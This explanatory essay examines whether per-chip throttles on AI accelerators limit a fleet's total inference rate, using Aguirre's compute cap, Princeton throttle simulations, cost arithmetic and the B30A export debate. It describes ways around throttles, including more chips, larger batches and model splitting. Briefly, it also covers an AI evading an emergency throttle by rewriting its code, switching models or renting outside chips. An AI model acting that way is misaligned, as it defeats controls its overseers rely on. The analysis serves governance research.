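# Per-chip throughput caps and the total inference rate of a fleet of AI chips

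## Why a limit on each chip does not by itself limit the total

An AI accelerator, or chip, is a processor built to carry out a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. AI models consist mostly of such calculations, which ordinary computer processors perform more slowly. Nvidia's H100, widely used in 2023 and 2024, is the usual point of reference. AI companies use their chips mainly for training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer questions, write code or do other work.

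A throttle is a hardware or firmware limit that keeps a chip below the speed it could otherwise reach. Some researchers see throttles as a safety measure. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, 2026) proposes circuits that cut a chip's AI performance by up to 80% while it runs. But a company or state runs its models on a fleet, which is all the chips it owns or rents. A throttle limits the speed of each chip but not the number of chips in the fleet. If every chip loses 80% of its speed, the company or state can restore its original total by using five times as many chips.

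### Tokens, prefill and decode

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word, so the natural measure of inference is tokens per second. Each request has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store the intermediate results in memory (the "KV cache") to avoid recomputing them. In decode, the chips produce the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it.

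Prefill and decode strain different parts of the chip. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the numbers set during training). For prompts of 8,000 tokens, prefill takes about one millisecond of arithmetic per user, while moving the data takes about one millisecond for the whole group of users, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. During decode, the rack has to read all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory for every step of the answer. At the rack's memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can read from their own memory), that takes almost 0.9 milliseconds per step, whether the rack is serving one user or hundreds.

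Operators therefore serve many users together, so that each read of the weights produces a token for every user. In Epoch AI's idealised model, the rack's total output rises until about 870 users share it. Beyond that, adding users slows the output each one receives without raising the total.

An operator can trade a fleet's total rate for faster individual answers, or the reverse. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) calculated both extremes for 1,000 units of a hypothetical inference chip running a very large model. With as many copies of the model as memory allows, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or about 20 million tokens per second in total. Set up for speed, with each instance of the model spread over ten chips, they run only 1,000 copies, each thirty times faster at 1,350 tokens per second, and the total falls to 1.35 million,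 about a fifteenth as much.

### What the total rate buys

The total inference rate determines how many copies of an AI system can work at once and how fast each works, which is the main reason anyone would want to limit it.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts total output into an equivalent number of human workers for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2025. Epoch AI used OpenAI's hardware and usage figures to estimate that the model produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million people. The second uses software tasks timed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person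 an hour, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

We can infer little about the labour market from an interval that wide. The width matters less for the question of limits, because halving the tokens halves the number of workers under either conversion. Epoch AI also points out that 7 million is small compared with the world's workforce but very large compared with the roughly 10,000 employees of the leading AI companies. If a company put most of its inference into AI research, it could develop its next models considerably faster, and those models could then take over more of the research.

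The speed of each system is a separate concern from total output. People have some chance to read what a thousand copies working at a human pace produce and to intervene, but they have much less chance with a system that thinks many times faster than they do, even if its total output is modest.

### Aguirre's proposed cap

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a numerical limit of this kind in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, and of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above top human level. He proposes caps on computation as one way to do this, partly to keep AI from "operating too quickly".

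Aguirre proposes a cap on FLOP per second, where one FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the "Inference Compute Rate" as the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous output. Only computations that could have changed an output count towards it. For a single model running steadily, Aguirre takes the rate to be roughly the full speed of the cluster (the group of linked chips) that runs it. He wants every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to set the limit initially at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, with a separate limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP on all the computation behind any output, including training.

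The cap applies to each AI system, not to each owner or chip. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that contains the proposal, describes a limit on the rate of computation that "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)" can perform, and the strictest risk tier in the appendixes covers "any model" above that rate. An owner could run several unconnected systems, each just under the limit, and the proposal does not limit their total. How to treat ten copies of the same model in ten data centres is less clear. "Any model" might mean all the copies together. But if the copies never exchange data, none of them can change another's output, and by Aguirre's definition their computations would count separately.

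The hardware would enforce the cap. Chips in any fast-linked cluster capable of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, one hundredth of the cap, would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold them, which would receive usage data and requests for further computation. Aguirre also lists a "speed limit" function. One way to build it is to give each chip a fixed list of the other chips it may connect to, which limits the number of chips only within each cluster. Those who hold the hardware would also report its total computation to a government agency, so a regulator could add up everything one owner runs, but the proposal doesn't limit that total.

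Aguirre estimates that 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second is very roughly 1,000 H100s doing inference, so the cap of 10<sup>20</sup> is about 100,000 H100s. The chip's specifications give a similar number. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation. Without sparsity, the rate is half that, or about 990 trillion, and reaching the cap takes about 101,000 chips.

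The number of chips needed to reach the cap depends on what a regulator counts. With 8-bit numbers, which are common in inference, an H100 runs twice as fast, so about 50,000 chips reach the cap. If the regulator counts operations actually performed, it takes more chips, because chips doing inference spend much of their time waiting for memory. Epoch AI assumes that they achieve 5% to 30% of their peak, in which case it would take between about 170,000 and 1 million H100s, working with 8-bit numbers, to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

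The cap is generous by any of these counts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so a single system of 100,000 H100s running at the cap could produce between 170 million and 1 billion tokens per second. The largest users have enough computing capacity for several such systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), and that roughly half of its compute that year went to inference. Half of that fleet would be enough for eight separate systems of 100,000 H100s, all within the limit. OpenAI owns very little of this hardware and rents the rest, so a limit on chips owned would not cover most of it.

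Aguirre concedes that faster hardware would bring smaller and smaller clusters under the rules, and that better algorithms might require a lower cap or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

### The arithmetic of a fleet

The total inference rate of a fleet is a sum over the types of chip in it:

total rate = sum over chip types of (number of chips) × (rate per chip, after any throttle) × (share of time in use)

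With *n* for the number of chips of type *i*, *r* for tokens per second per chip and *u* for the share of time in use, this is

$$R = \sum_i n_i \, r_i \, u_i$$

A throttle changes only *r*. If a throttled chip keeps a fraction *s* of its original rate (the retained fraction), *r* becomes *s* × *r*. The owner still decides how many chips to run and for how many hours. If the chips are idle half the time and the work can wait, the owner can make up part of the loss by running them longer, without buying anything.

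Epoch AI used the same multiplication to estimate how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. It counted 27,000 racks of GB200 chips and, after correcting its model against real benchmarks, estimated 400,000 output tokens per second for each rack, or 10.8 billion for all of them. Adding 21,000 racks of the faster GB300 brings the total to about 20 billion tokens per second.

That figure is for prompts of 8,000 tokens. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same racks produce only 500 million output tokens per second, one-fortieth as many. The rate per chip therefore depends on the model and the length of the requests as well as on the chip. Comparing a fleet before and after a throttle is valid only if the model and request length stay the same.

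An invented example makes the effect of a throttle easy to follow. A company has 10,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, all running the same model on the same kind of request and in use all the time. The total is 20 million tokens per second. The company and its numbers are made up, but the rate per chip is realistic. vLLM, a project that makes open-source software for running models, reports a sustained 2,200 tokens per second per chip on Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives 22,300 output tokens per second for a machine with eight H100s, or about 2,800 per chip. (The same system processed 52,300 input tokens per second per machine, which shows how much cheaper a token is in prefill than in decode.)

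Now suppose a throttle with *s* = 0.2 takes effect, which matches the largest cut that Ma reports for a single mechanism. Each chip's output drops to 400 tokens per second and the fleet's to 4 million. The company can make up the missing 16 million tokens per second with more throttled chips or with legacy chips, which were made before the throttle was required. The legacy chips in this example are an older, slower design that produces 800 tokens per second.

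| Fleet | Calculation | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Before the throttle | 10,000 × 2,000 | 20 million |
| After the throttle | 10,000 × 400 | 4 million |
| With 40,000 more throttled chips | 50,000 × 400 | 20 million |
| With 20,000 legacy chips | 10,000 × 400 + 20,000 × 800 | 20 million |

Before the throttle, a legacy chip did 40% of the work of a new one, so there was little reason to want it. After the throttle, it does twice the work of a new one, so the company needs only half as many legacy chips as throttled ones for the same work.

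Neither purchase necessarily restores the speed of a single answer. The 50,000 throttled chips produce as many tokens as the original 10,000 did, but if each copy of the model runs on the same number of chips as before, each user waits longer for a reply. The company can speed up each copy by spreading it over more chips, but the fleet then produces fewer tokens in total, as in Dean's trade-off between copies and speed.

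## How a throttle on one chip changes what a fleet can produce

The throttle in the invented example cut every chip's output by 80%, whatever the chip was doing. A real throttle limits something more specific, such as the chip's arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Cutting one of these can leave the chip's output unchanged or reduce it by the same percentage. The loss depends on the phase (prefill or decode), how many requests the chip serves together, and the model.

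### The rate of one chip

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the simplest case, a single chip that holds a whole model. At each step of decode, the chip reads all the weights once and does about two operations per weight for each request in its batch, the group of requests that it serves together. The reading and the arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two sets the length of the step:

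$$t = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* the bytes per weight, *b* the number of requests in the batch, *B* the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and *C* the arithmetic speed in operations per second. Each step yields *b* tokens, so the chip's rate in tokens per second is

$$r = \frac{b}{t} = \min\left(\frac{bB}{pN},\ \frac{C}{2N}\right)$$

The first term (memory) grows with the batch, while the second (arithmetic) stays the same. They are equal at a batch size of *pC*/2*B*, which is about 300 requests for an H100, with its 990 trillion operations per second and memory bandwidth of about 3.3 trillion bytes per second. Memory bandwidth limits throughput for smaller batches, and arithmetic speed limits it for larger ones.

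In prefill, *b* is the number of prompt tokens rather than the number of requests. A single prompt of 4,096 tokens puts *b* far above 300, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits its throughput.

The table applies the formula to an H100 running Llama 3 8B, a Meta model whose 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. The rates are theoretical maximums in tokens per second.

| | Decode, 32 requests | Decode, 128 requests | Prefill, 4,096-token prompt |
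|---|---|---|---|
| No throttle | 6,600 | 26,400 | 61,900 |
| Memory bandwidth cut to 1/8 | 825 | 3,300 | 61,900 |
| Arithmetic speed cut to 1/8 | 6,600 | 7,700 | 7,700 |

The bandwidth cut reduces decode output by seven eighths and doesn't affect prefill. The arithmetic cut reduces prefill output by seven eighths but doesn't affect decode at a batch size of 32, because a batch that small leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. At a batch size of 128, less of that capacity is idle, and the same cut reduces decode output by 71%.

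The operator also controls the batch size. Cutting memory bandwidth to one eighth raises the batch size at which the two terms are equal from 300 requests to 2,400. By this formula, an operator with 2,400 requests waiting could serve them all in one batch and get the full 61,900 tokens per second from a single throttled chip, without buying more hardware. Each user would then get a token every 39 milliseconds instead of every 4.8.

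In practice the KV cache prevents most of this. Every request has its own cache, which the chip must store and read again at each step, so a larger batch doesn't spread that work over more users. If each cache takes *K* bytes, the memory term becomes *bB*/(*pN* + *bK*), which stays below *B*/*K* however large the batch. When prompts are long, *K* is large, and a cut in memory bandwidth reduces throughput by nearly the same factor at any batch size.

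A given throttle slows some models more than others. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, compresses its KV cache, which requires about four times as much arithmetic in attention, the operation that relates each new token to the earlier ones. Erdil expects arithmetic, not memory bandwidth, to limit inference on such models when contexts are long. Ma, approximating the same design for contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, concludes that memory bandwidth still limits decode. If Erdil is right about long contexts, an owner could reduce the effect of a bandwidth throttle by switching to a model of this type.

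Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to a bandwidth throttle than conventional models. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of weights, or experts, but the requests in a batch use different ones. Suppose each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random. By Erdil's formula, a batch of 128 requests then uses about 98% of the experts. The chip reads nearly all the weights but does only a fraction of the arithmetic that a conventional model of the same size would need, so during decode it uses all its bandwidth and leaves some of its arithmetic capacity idle.

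### The Princeton simulations

Ma and three co-authors at Princeton University tested cuts of this kind in July 2026 on a cycle-by-cycle simulation of an A100, the predecessor of the H100. They ran two matrix multiplications typical of language models, one shaped like prefill (4,096 tokens at once) and one like decode (128). They cut ten resources in turn to as little as one eighth of normal, or raised a delay to as much as eight times its normal length, and measured how much longer the calculation took.

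They selected four mechanisms, all of which act on the chip's internal memory:

- **L2 cache size.** The L2 cache is a store that all the chip's cores share. The throttle blocks new data from entering most of it.
- **L2 latency.** The throttle holds each request to the cache for a set number of cycles.
- **L2 bandwidth.** The cache may send at most one reply every few cycles.
- **Shared memory ports.** Each core has a small store of its own, and the throttle reduces how many parts of it the core can use at once.

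The next table gives the losses at the deepest cut and the number of throttled chips needed to replace one unthrottled chip. That number is 1/*s*, where *s* is the fraction of its throughput that a throttled chip retains.

| Mechanism | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Throttled chips per unthrottled chip, prefill | Same, decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
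| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Shared memory ports | 63% | 17% | 2.7 | 1.2 |

None of the four throttles cuts throughput by 80% in both phases, so the five-to-one ratio holds only for the phase that the throttle targets. Suppose an operator has 100 chips and uses 30 for prefill and 70 for decode. (Operators commonly use separate groups of chips for the two phases.) With the L2 cache throttle, the operator needs 150 chips for prefill and 72 for decode, or 222 in total. With the L2 latency throttle, it needs 31 and 350, or 381. It would need about five times the original fleet only if both throttles were on, when the total would be about 515 chips, assuming that the two don't affect each other.

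Slowing one of the chip's clocks has a broader effect. Running the on-chip network's clock at one eighth of its normal speed cuts throughput by 87% in prefill and 59% in decode, and the same operator would need about 400 chips. Ma rejected the clocks because slowing them would also hurt non-AI work. The four mechanisms Ma chose affected most of the six other programs in the test much less than the language model. Someone who cared only about limiting the fleet's total output might choose to slow a clock instead.

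The simulations also depart from the simple formula. When memory bandwidth falls to one eighth, the formula gives a loss of 87.5% for a calculation that waits only on bandwidth, but the same cut to the simulated chip's main memory bandwidth reduced decode throughput by only 51%. Lengthening the L2 delay reduced it more, which suggests that the simulated decode step spent much of its time waiting for individual reads to return and was limited less by the volume of data. Software that keeps more reads in progress at once might therefore lose less speed to the L2 latency throttle and more to a bandwidth cut. Ma argues that little room for such tuning remains, because the test programs already adapt to the hardware.

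An operator with enough requests, and enough memory for their caches, could also avoid much of the L2 latency throttle's effect by running decode in larger batches. When Ma varied the number of tokens processed together from 128 to 4,096, the L2 latency throttle worked well at the low end and the other three throttles worked well at the high end, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024. A regulator could prevent this by combining throttle mechanisms.

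These are simulations of a single chip, and nobody has built the throttles in hardware. Large models need several chips. Llama 3 70B, one of the three models whose dimensions the team used to check its results, has 140 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits each, more than an A100 can hold. Chips that share a model spend part of their time exchanging data, and a throttle on the chip's internal memory may not slow that exchange. If unthrottled chips spend a fifth of their time exchanging data and the throttle makes everything else five times slower, the job takes 4.2 times as long, so it takes 4.2 throttled chips to replace one unthrottled chip.

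Ma's team does not consider an owner who adds chips. The section on circumvention covers an AI that rewrites its own low-level code to suit the reduced resources and one that switches to a smaller model. Elsewhere the team writes that a throttled AI has two options: take longer to produce output of the same quality, or keep up its pace with a weaker model. Running the same model on more chips would be a third.

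The omission is reasonable for the emergency the team has in mind, in which someone throttles the chips running a misbehaving AI system. Even the slowest throttle settles within about 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which looks like a slip.) Buying and installing chips takes far longer than such an emergency is likely to last, although an AI that could rent chips elsewhere might respond faster. The omission is less reasonable for a permanent throttle, because the owner has years to add chips.

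### Why the total adds up across chips

Extra chips restore the total because separate requests don't depend on one another. Erdil contrasts this with training, in which chips working on different data must combine their results after every step to keep all copies of the model the same. In inference the weights don't change, so each copy can process its requests without anything from the others. He also finds that when more requests are waiting than the best batch size can take, the operator does better to send the surplus to more copies, because a larger batch would slow every answer without making any of them cheaper.

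In benchmark tests, output grows almost in proportion to the number of chips. The industry's standard benchmark is MLPerf Inference, and MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind it, describes its results as representative and reproducible. In the latest round, in September 2026, Nvidia entered a system of 288 GB300 chips in four racks. It reached 99% of four times the output of a single rack, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. In the previous round, in April, AMD reported 93% to 98% efficiency across 11 machines, according to The Decoder. At 93% efficiency, an owner would need 5.4 times as many chips, instead of five times, to make up for an 80% throttle. Manufacturers run these tests on systems they have tuned themselves, so an ordinary operator may do somewhat worse.

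Distance between sites also matters little when each site handles its own requests. In April, Dell and MangoBoost entered a combined system with AMD chips at sites in the United States and Korea, which produced about 142,000 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B. A signal takes roughly 50 milliseconds to cross the Pacific by cable, which adds little to the wait for an answer. But if a single copy of the model were split between the two countries, the sites would have to exchange data about 320 times for every token, so each token would take around 16 seconds.

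StorageReview reports Nvidia's April results on the same benchmark for 288 GB300 chips running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The system produced 2,494,310 tokens per second in the offline test, where all requests are available from the start and no answer has a deadline. It produced 1,555,110 in the server test, where requests arrive over time and answers must come promptly. Per chip, that is about 8,660 tokens per second offline and 5,400 in the server test, a drop of 38%. The drop was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B in September 2025, when Nvidia listed 18,370 tokens per second per chip offline, 16,099 in the server test and 15,284 in an interactive test with stricter deadlines.

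If a throttle cut each GB300 chip's throughput in the offline test by 80%, each chip would produce about 1,730 tokens per second. Matching the original total of 2.5 million tokens per second would then take about 1,440 chips, or 20 racks instead of four. Nvidia tested only four racks, but the model copies in the other 16 would not need to communicate any more than those in the first four.

The per-chip rate also rises over time as software improves, even if the throttle doesn't change. Nvidia reports that better software alone raised performance up to 1.6-fold between the April and September rounds. After an 80% throttle, an owner who gained that much would need about three times the original number of chips to restore the original total, instead of five times.

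New chips have a larger effect. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which entered the benchmark in September, delivered 2.5 to 3.7 times the performance of the GB300, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. Throttled by 80%, a Vera Rubin chip would still do between half and three quarters of the work of an unthrottled GB300. The advantage may be greater for AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, claims more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt on a new benchmark for agents. This is the company's own figure, and the gain per chip would be larger because a Vera Rubin chip draws about 1.6 times as much power as a GB300. A throttle defined as a percentage of each chip's normal speed therefore allows more tokens per chip with every generation.

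### The speed of a single answer

Adding copies of a model on more chips restores the fleet's total output, but each user still waits longer. If a throttle cuts decode speed by 80%, an answer that used to take 20 seconds takes 100. A company with five times as many chips matches its old total by generating five times as many answers at once.

This matters little to a company that serves millions of unrelated users, if those users will accept the wait. It matters much more when each step of the work depends on the last, as when an agent writes a program, tests it and fixes the errors.

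The owner can win back some of the speed by splitting each copy of the model over more chips. Each chip then holds a slice of every layer and reads only that slice, so the reading takes less time. But the chips must combine their partial results several times in each layer before any of them can go on. Erdil gives the time per token, at the best batch size, as

$$t = 2Lmh\left(\sqrt{G} - 1\right) + \frac{pN}{GB}$$

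where *G* is the number of chips that share the copy, *L* the number of layers, *m* the number of exchanges per layer (four in a typical model) and *h* the delay for a message from one chip to the next, about one microsecond. The reading time, on the right, shrinks as chips are added. The communication time grows with the square root of *G*, because each exchange involves only about that many chips. Beyond a certain number, a further chip adds more delay than it saves, and the answer gets slower whatever the owner is willing to pay. The fastest arrangement uses

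$$G^* = \left(\frac{pN}{LmhB}\right)^{2/3}$$

chips. For H100s, the fastest possible rate ranges from 966 tokens per second on 11 chips for Llama 3 8B to 56 tokens per second on 173 chips for GPT-4, for which Erdil used an outside description of the design. Llama 3 70B reaches 234 tokens per second on 26 chips.

The next table adds a throttle to the same formula for Llama 3 70B. Two rows cut memory bandwidth to one fifth, and the last keeps full memory bandwidth but makes communication between chips five times slower.

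| Llama 3 70B on H100s | Chips per copy | Tokens per second in one answer |
|---|---|---|
| No throttle | 26 | 234 |
| Memory bandwidth cut to 1/5, same split | 26 | 93 |
| Memory bandwidth cut to 1/5, best split | 75 | 130 |
| Communication five times slower, best split | 9 | 90 |

An 80% cut in memory bandwidth lowers the best speed by only about 45% if the owner can put 75 chips on each copy of the model instead of 26. Slower communication lowers it more, because extra chips can't make up for it. Throttling the links between chips would therefore limit the speed of single answers more effectively than throttling their memory. Erdil finds that in ordinary operation, too, communication delays hold back large-scale inference more than memory bandwidth does.

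The formula overestimates the speed of real systems because it assumes that messages have no fixed overhead and that links can carry any amount of data. Erdil later uses more exact delays from Nvidia's communication software, which add a fixed 6.8 microseconds to each exchange and another 10 for every doubling in the number of machines. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 320 exchanges per token. The fixed part alone adds up to 2.2 milliseconds per token, which would limit a single answer to about 460 tokens per second even if memory reads and arithmetic took no time. In 2024, the fastest commercial service on Nvidia chips ran this model at about 150 tokens per second, compared with the theoretical 234.

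It is unclear how the Princeton mechanisms would affect a model split over many chips. Data arriving from other chips also passes through the memory system, so a throttle on the L2 cache could slow communication between chips as well as memory reads. In that case, splitting the model would recover less throughput than the table suggests.

Speculative decoding is another way to recover speed, this time in software. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. When the draft is good, this produces several tokens for one reading of the weights. The technique has become common enough that MLCommons allows it in the interactive test for DeepSeek-R1. Because it processes more tokens per step, it may also weaken throttles that work best on small batches, such as the L2 latency throttle.

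Generating answers faster reduces a fleet's total output. In Erdil's simple model, running at the highest possible speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as the most efficient arrangement, and he expects the true ratio to be higher because real links have limited capacity. An owner would need more than five throttled chips for each original one to maintain the fleet's original total output while running at the highest speed the throttle allows.

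With enough chips, though, the owner can have both. In the example with one fifth of the memory bandwidth, Llama 3 70B can't generate a single answer faster than about 130 tokens per second, however it is split across chips. An owner with 7,500 chips can run 100 copies at that speed, and one with 75,000 chips can run 1,000. The throttle limits how fast each copy answers, but the number of copies depends only on how many chips the owner can get.

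## Making up the loss with more throttled chips

An owner who wants to restore a fleet's original rate has to pay for extra chips and for the space, networking and electricity they need. The total cost may be a little higher than before the throttle or several times as high, depending mainly on the price of a throttled chip.

### The cost of restoring a rate

Take a fleet of *N* unthrottled chips. Each costs *p* to buy and *o* for everything else it needs, such as its share of the server, the network, the building and the electricity. The fleet costs *N*(*p* + *o*). A throttled chip costs *q* and keeps a fraction *s* of its rate, so the owner needs *N*/*s* of them and pays *N*(*q* + *o*)/*s*. Dividing the new cost by the old one gives the cost multiple:

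$$M = \frac{q + o}{s\,(p + o)}$$

Suppose the manufacturer designs a chip with one-fifth of the silicon and memory and sells it for one-fifth of the price. Then *q* = *sp*, and the multiple becomes

$$M = \frac{p + o/s}{p + o}$$

The owner spends the same on chips as before, and only the other costs multiply. If the manufacturer instead builds the full chip, slows it with firmware and charges full price, then *q* = *p* and the multiple is 1/*s*, or five when *s* = 0.2.

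The gap between these two results depends on how large *o* is. Figures in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), give a rough estimate. Using Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters that companies built to train leading models, IFP assigns 71% of a cluster's cost to servers, 19% to the network between them and 10% to energy. It puts a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips at $530,000, and the chips make up 80% of that. Chips are therefore about 57% of the total cost and everything else is about 43%, which gives the multiples below.

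| Retained fraction *s* | Throttled chips per original chip | Cost multiple, price cut in proportion | Cost multiple, full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.9 | 10 |

These numbers are somewhat too high, because they assume that supporting a weak chip costs as much as supporting a strong one, and a weaker chip usually draws less power. Also, an owner who already has the original chips when a firmware throttle takes effect only has to buy the additional ones, which at *s* = 0.2 means four more for each chip in the fleet.

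Weaker chips sometimes sell at a proportionally lower price. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compare the H100 with Huawei's Ascend 910B. The Ascend had 38% of the H100's arithmetic speed and cost about 36% as much ($16,000 against $44,000). It was not a throttled chip, but a buyer choosing between the two had to weigh speed against price, as a buyer considering throttled chips would.

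The multiple also shrinks with time. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, an owner with a constant chip budget makes up a fivefold loss in about four years, if the throttle stays at the same percentage of each new chip's speed. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate uses peak arithmetic speed and most of the growth came in one spurt, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

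### Nvidia's B30A

In 2025 Nvidia lobbied the US government for permission to sell China a cut-down Blackwell chip, which the press called the B30A. The full version, the B300, has two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to press reports, the B30A would have one die and four stacks. That would halve both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, so *s* would be about 0.5 in both prefill and decode, whereas each of the Princeton throttles mainly slows one phase.

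The B30A's reported price was about $22,500, compared with $53,000 for a B300. Two B30As would cost about $8,000 less than the one B300 they would replace. A B30A cluster that matched a B300 cluster would still cost more, because the owner would need twice as much of nearly everything else.

IFP estimated how much more in an appendix. It had no prices for complete B30A servers, so it used the ratio of server price to chip price for older chips. An eight-chip server costs about 10 times as much as a single chip for the H200, and about 13 times as much for the H20, Nvidia's earlier cut-down chip for China. Those ratios give $530,000 for a B300 server and $293,000 for a B30A server. IFP also assumed that a B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, the same ratio as between H200 and H20 servers, and that network costs grow in proportion to the number of chips.

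| Cost | Share of a B300 cluster's cost | Multiple for a matching B30A cluster | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Network | 19% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.24 |

IFP's summary rounds this to about 20%. The general formula gave 1.4 for *s* = 0.5, and the difference comes from the lower power draw and a chip price slightly below half.

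The result barely changes if the power assumption is wrong. If a B30A server drew exactly half as much power as a B300 server, the total would be 1.26. The chip price matters far more. IFP notes that Nvidia might have made a weaker chip by disabling cores in a finished B200 or B300. If Nvidia had charged the full B300 price for such a chip with half the performance, the same calculation would give about 1.9.

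The 24% figure applies to training clusters, which need a lot of networking. An inference fleet whose model copies each fit in one rack might need less networking, which would make the surcharge smaller.

### What B30A sales would have done to the totals

IFP then estimated how much new computing power each country would acquire in 2026, counting two B30As as one B300. It started with a forecast that US chip companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s that year and Chinese companies 167,000. It based the US figure on Nvidia's revenue, prices and expected growth, then scaled it up using Nvidia's 63% share of the advanced packaging that nearly all US AI chips need. For the Chinese figure, it averaged two forecasts for Huawei and added 50% for other Chinese companies.

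It assumed that US companies get three-quarters of whatever doesn't go to China. With no exports and no smuggling, they get 5.17 million B300 equivalents, or 31 times China's 167,000. If China instead buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output, which was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls, that adds 1.13 million B300 equivalents (about 2.3 million B30As) to China's total, and the US lead falls to 4.0 times.

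The other scenarios vary how much China buys and whether factories can raise their output to meet the extra demand.

| What China gets from US chip companies | US lead if output can grow | US lead if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips, 4% of planned US output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
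| 45% of all US companies' planned output | 1.6 | 0.9 (China ahead) |

(For the 1.6 in the last row, IFP's text gives China's purchases as 31% of planned output, but the result only follows from 45%.)

Halving each chip does not change these numbers, because IFP assumes that Chinese buyers would take twice as many. The outcome depends on how many chips are sold. By the same arithmetic, capping sales at 500,000 B30As would have left the US with a lead of about 12.

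The scenarios are weaker evidence than the cost estimate. The B30A was hypothetical, and its specifications came from press reports. The purchase shares of 26% and 45% are guesses about demand, and Chinese regulators had recently banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips. IFP expected those bans to be short-lived or narrow. It also recommends tightening export controls, especially on the machines that make chips.

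According to IFP, the main argument for selling is that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from someone. If they can't buy from Nvidia, the revenue goes to Huawei and other Chinese makers, which can then improve their chips and compete with US companies around the world. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us". According to Blablová and Rahman, he also told President Trump that the US had to keep exporting chips to stay ahead in AI.

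Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. If the price fell in proportion, matching an uncapped fleet's total inference rate with such chips would cost only about 20% to 40% more. In October, a White House adviser set a condition that would have mattered more, saying the administration would approve only less advanced chips, and only in quantities that preserved the US lead in computing power.

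IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so US sales would add to China's total without displacing much of Huawei's output. It also expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever the US does. The US government decided against allowing B30A sales in November 2025 but approved sales of the older H200 a month later.

### Computer exports in the 1990s

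Per-machine limits have failed before. In the 1990s, the US required a licence to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, measuring speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, civilian buyers in those countries could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. By August 2000, the government had raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS, just above the 26,000 it expected from a widely available eight-processor machine in early 2001.

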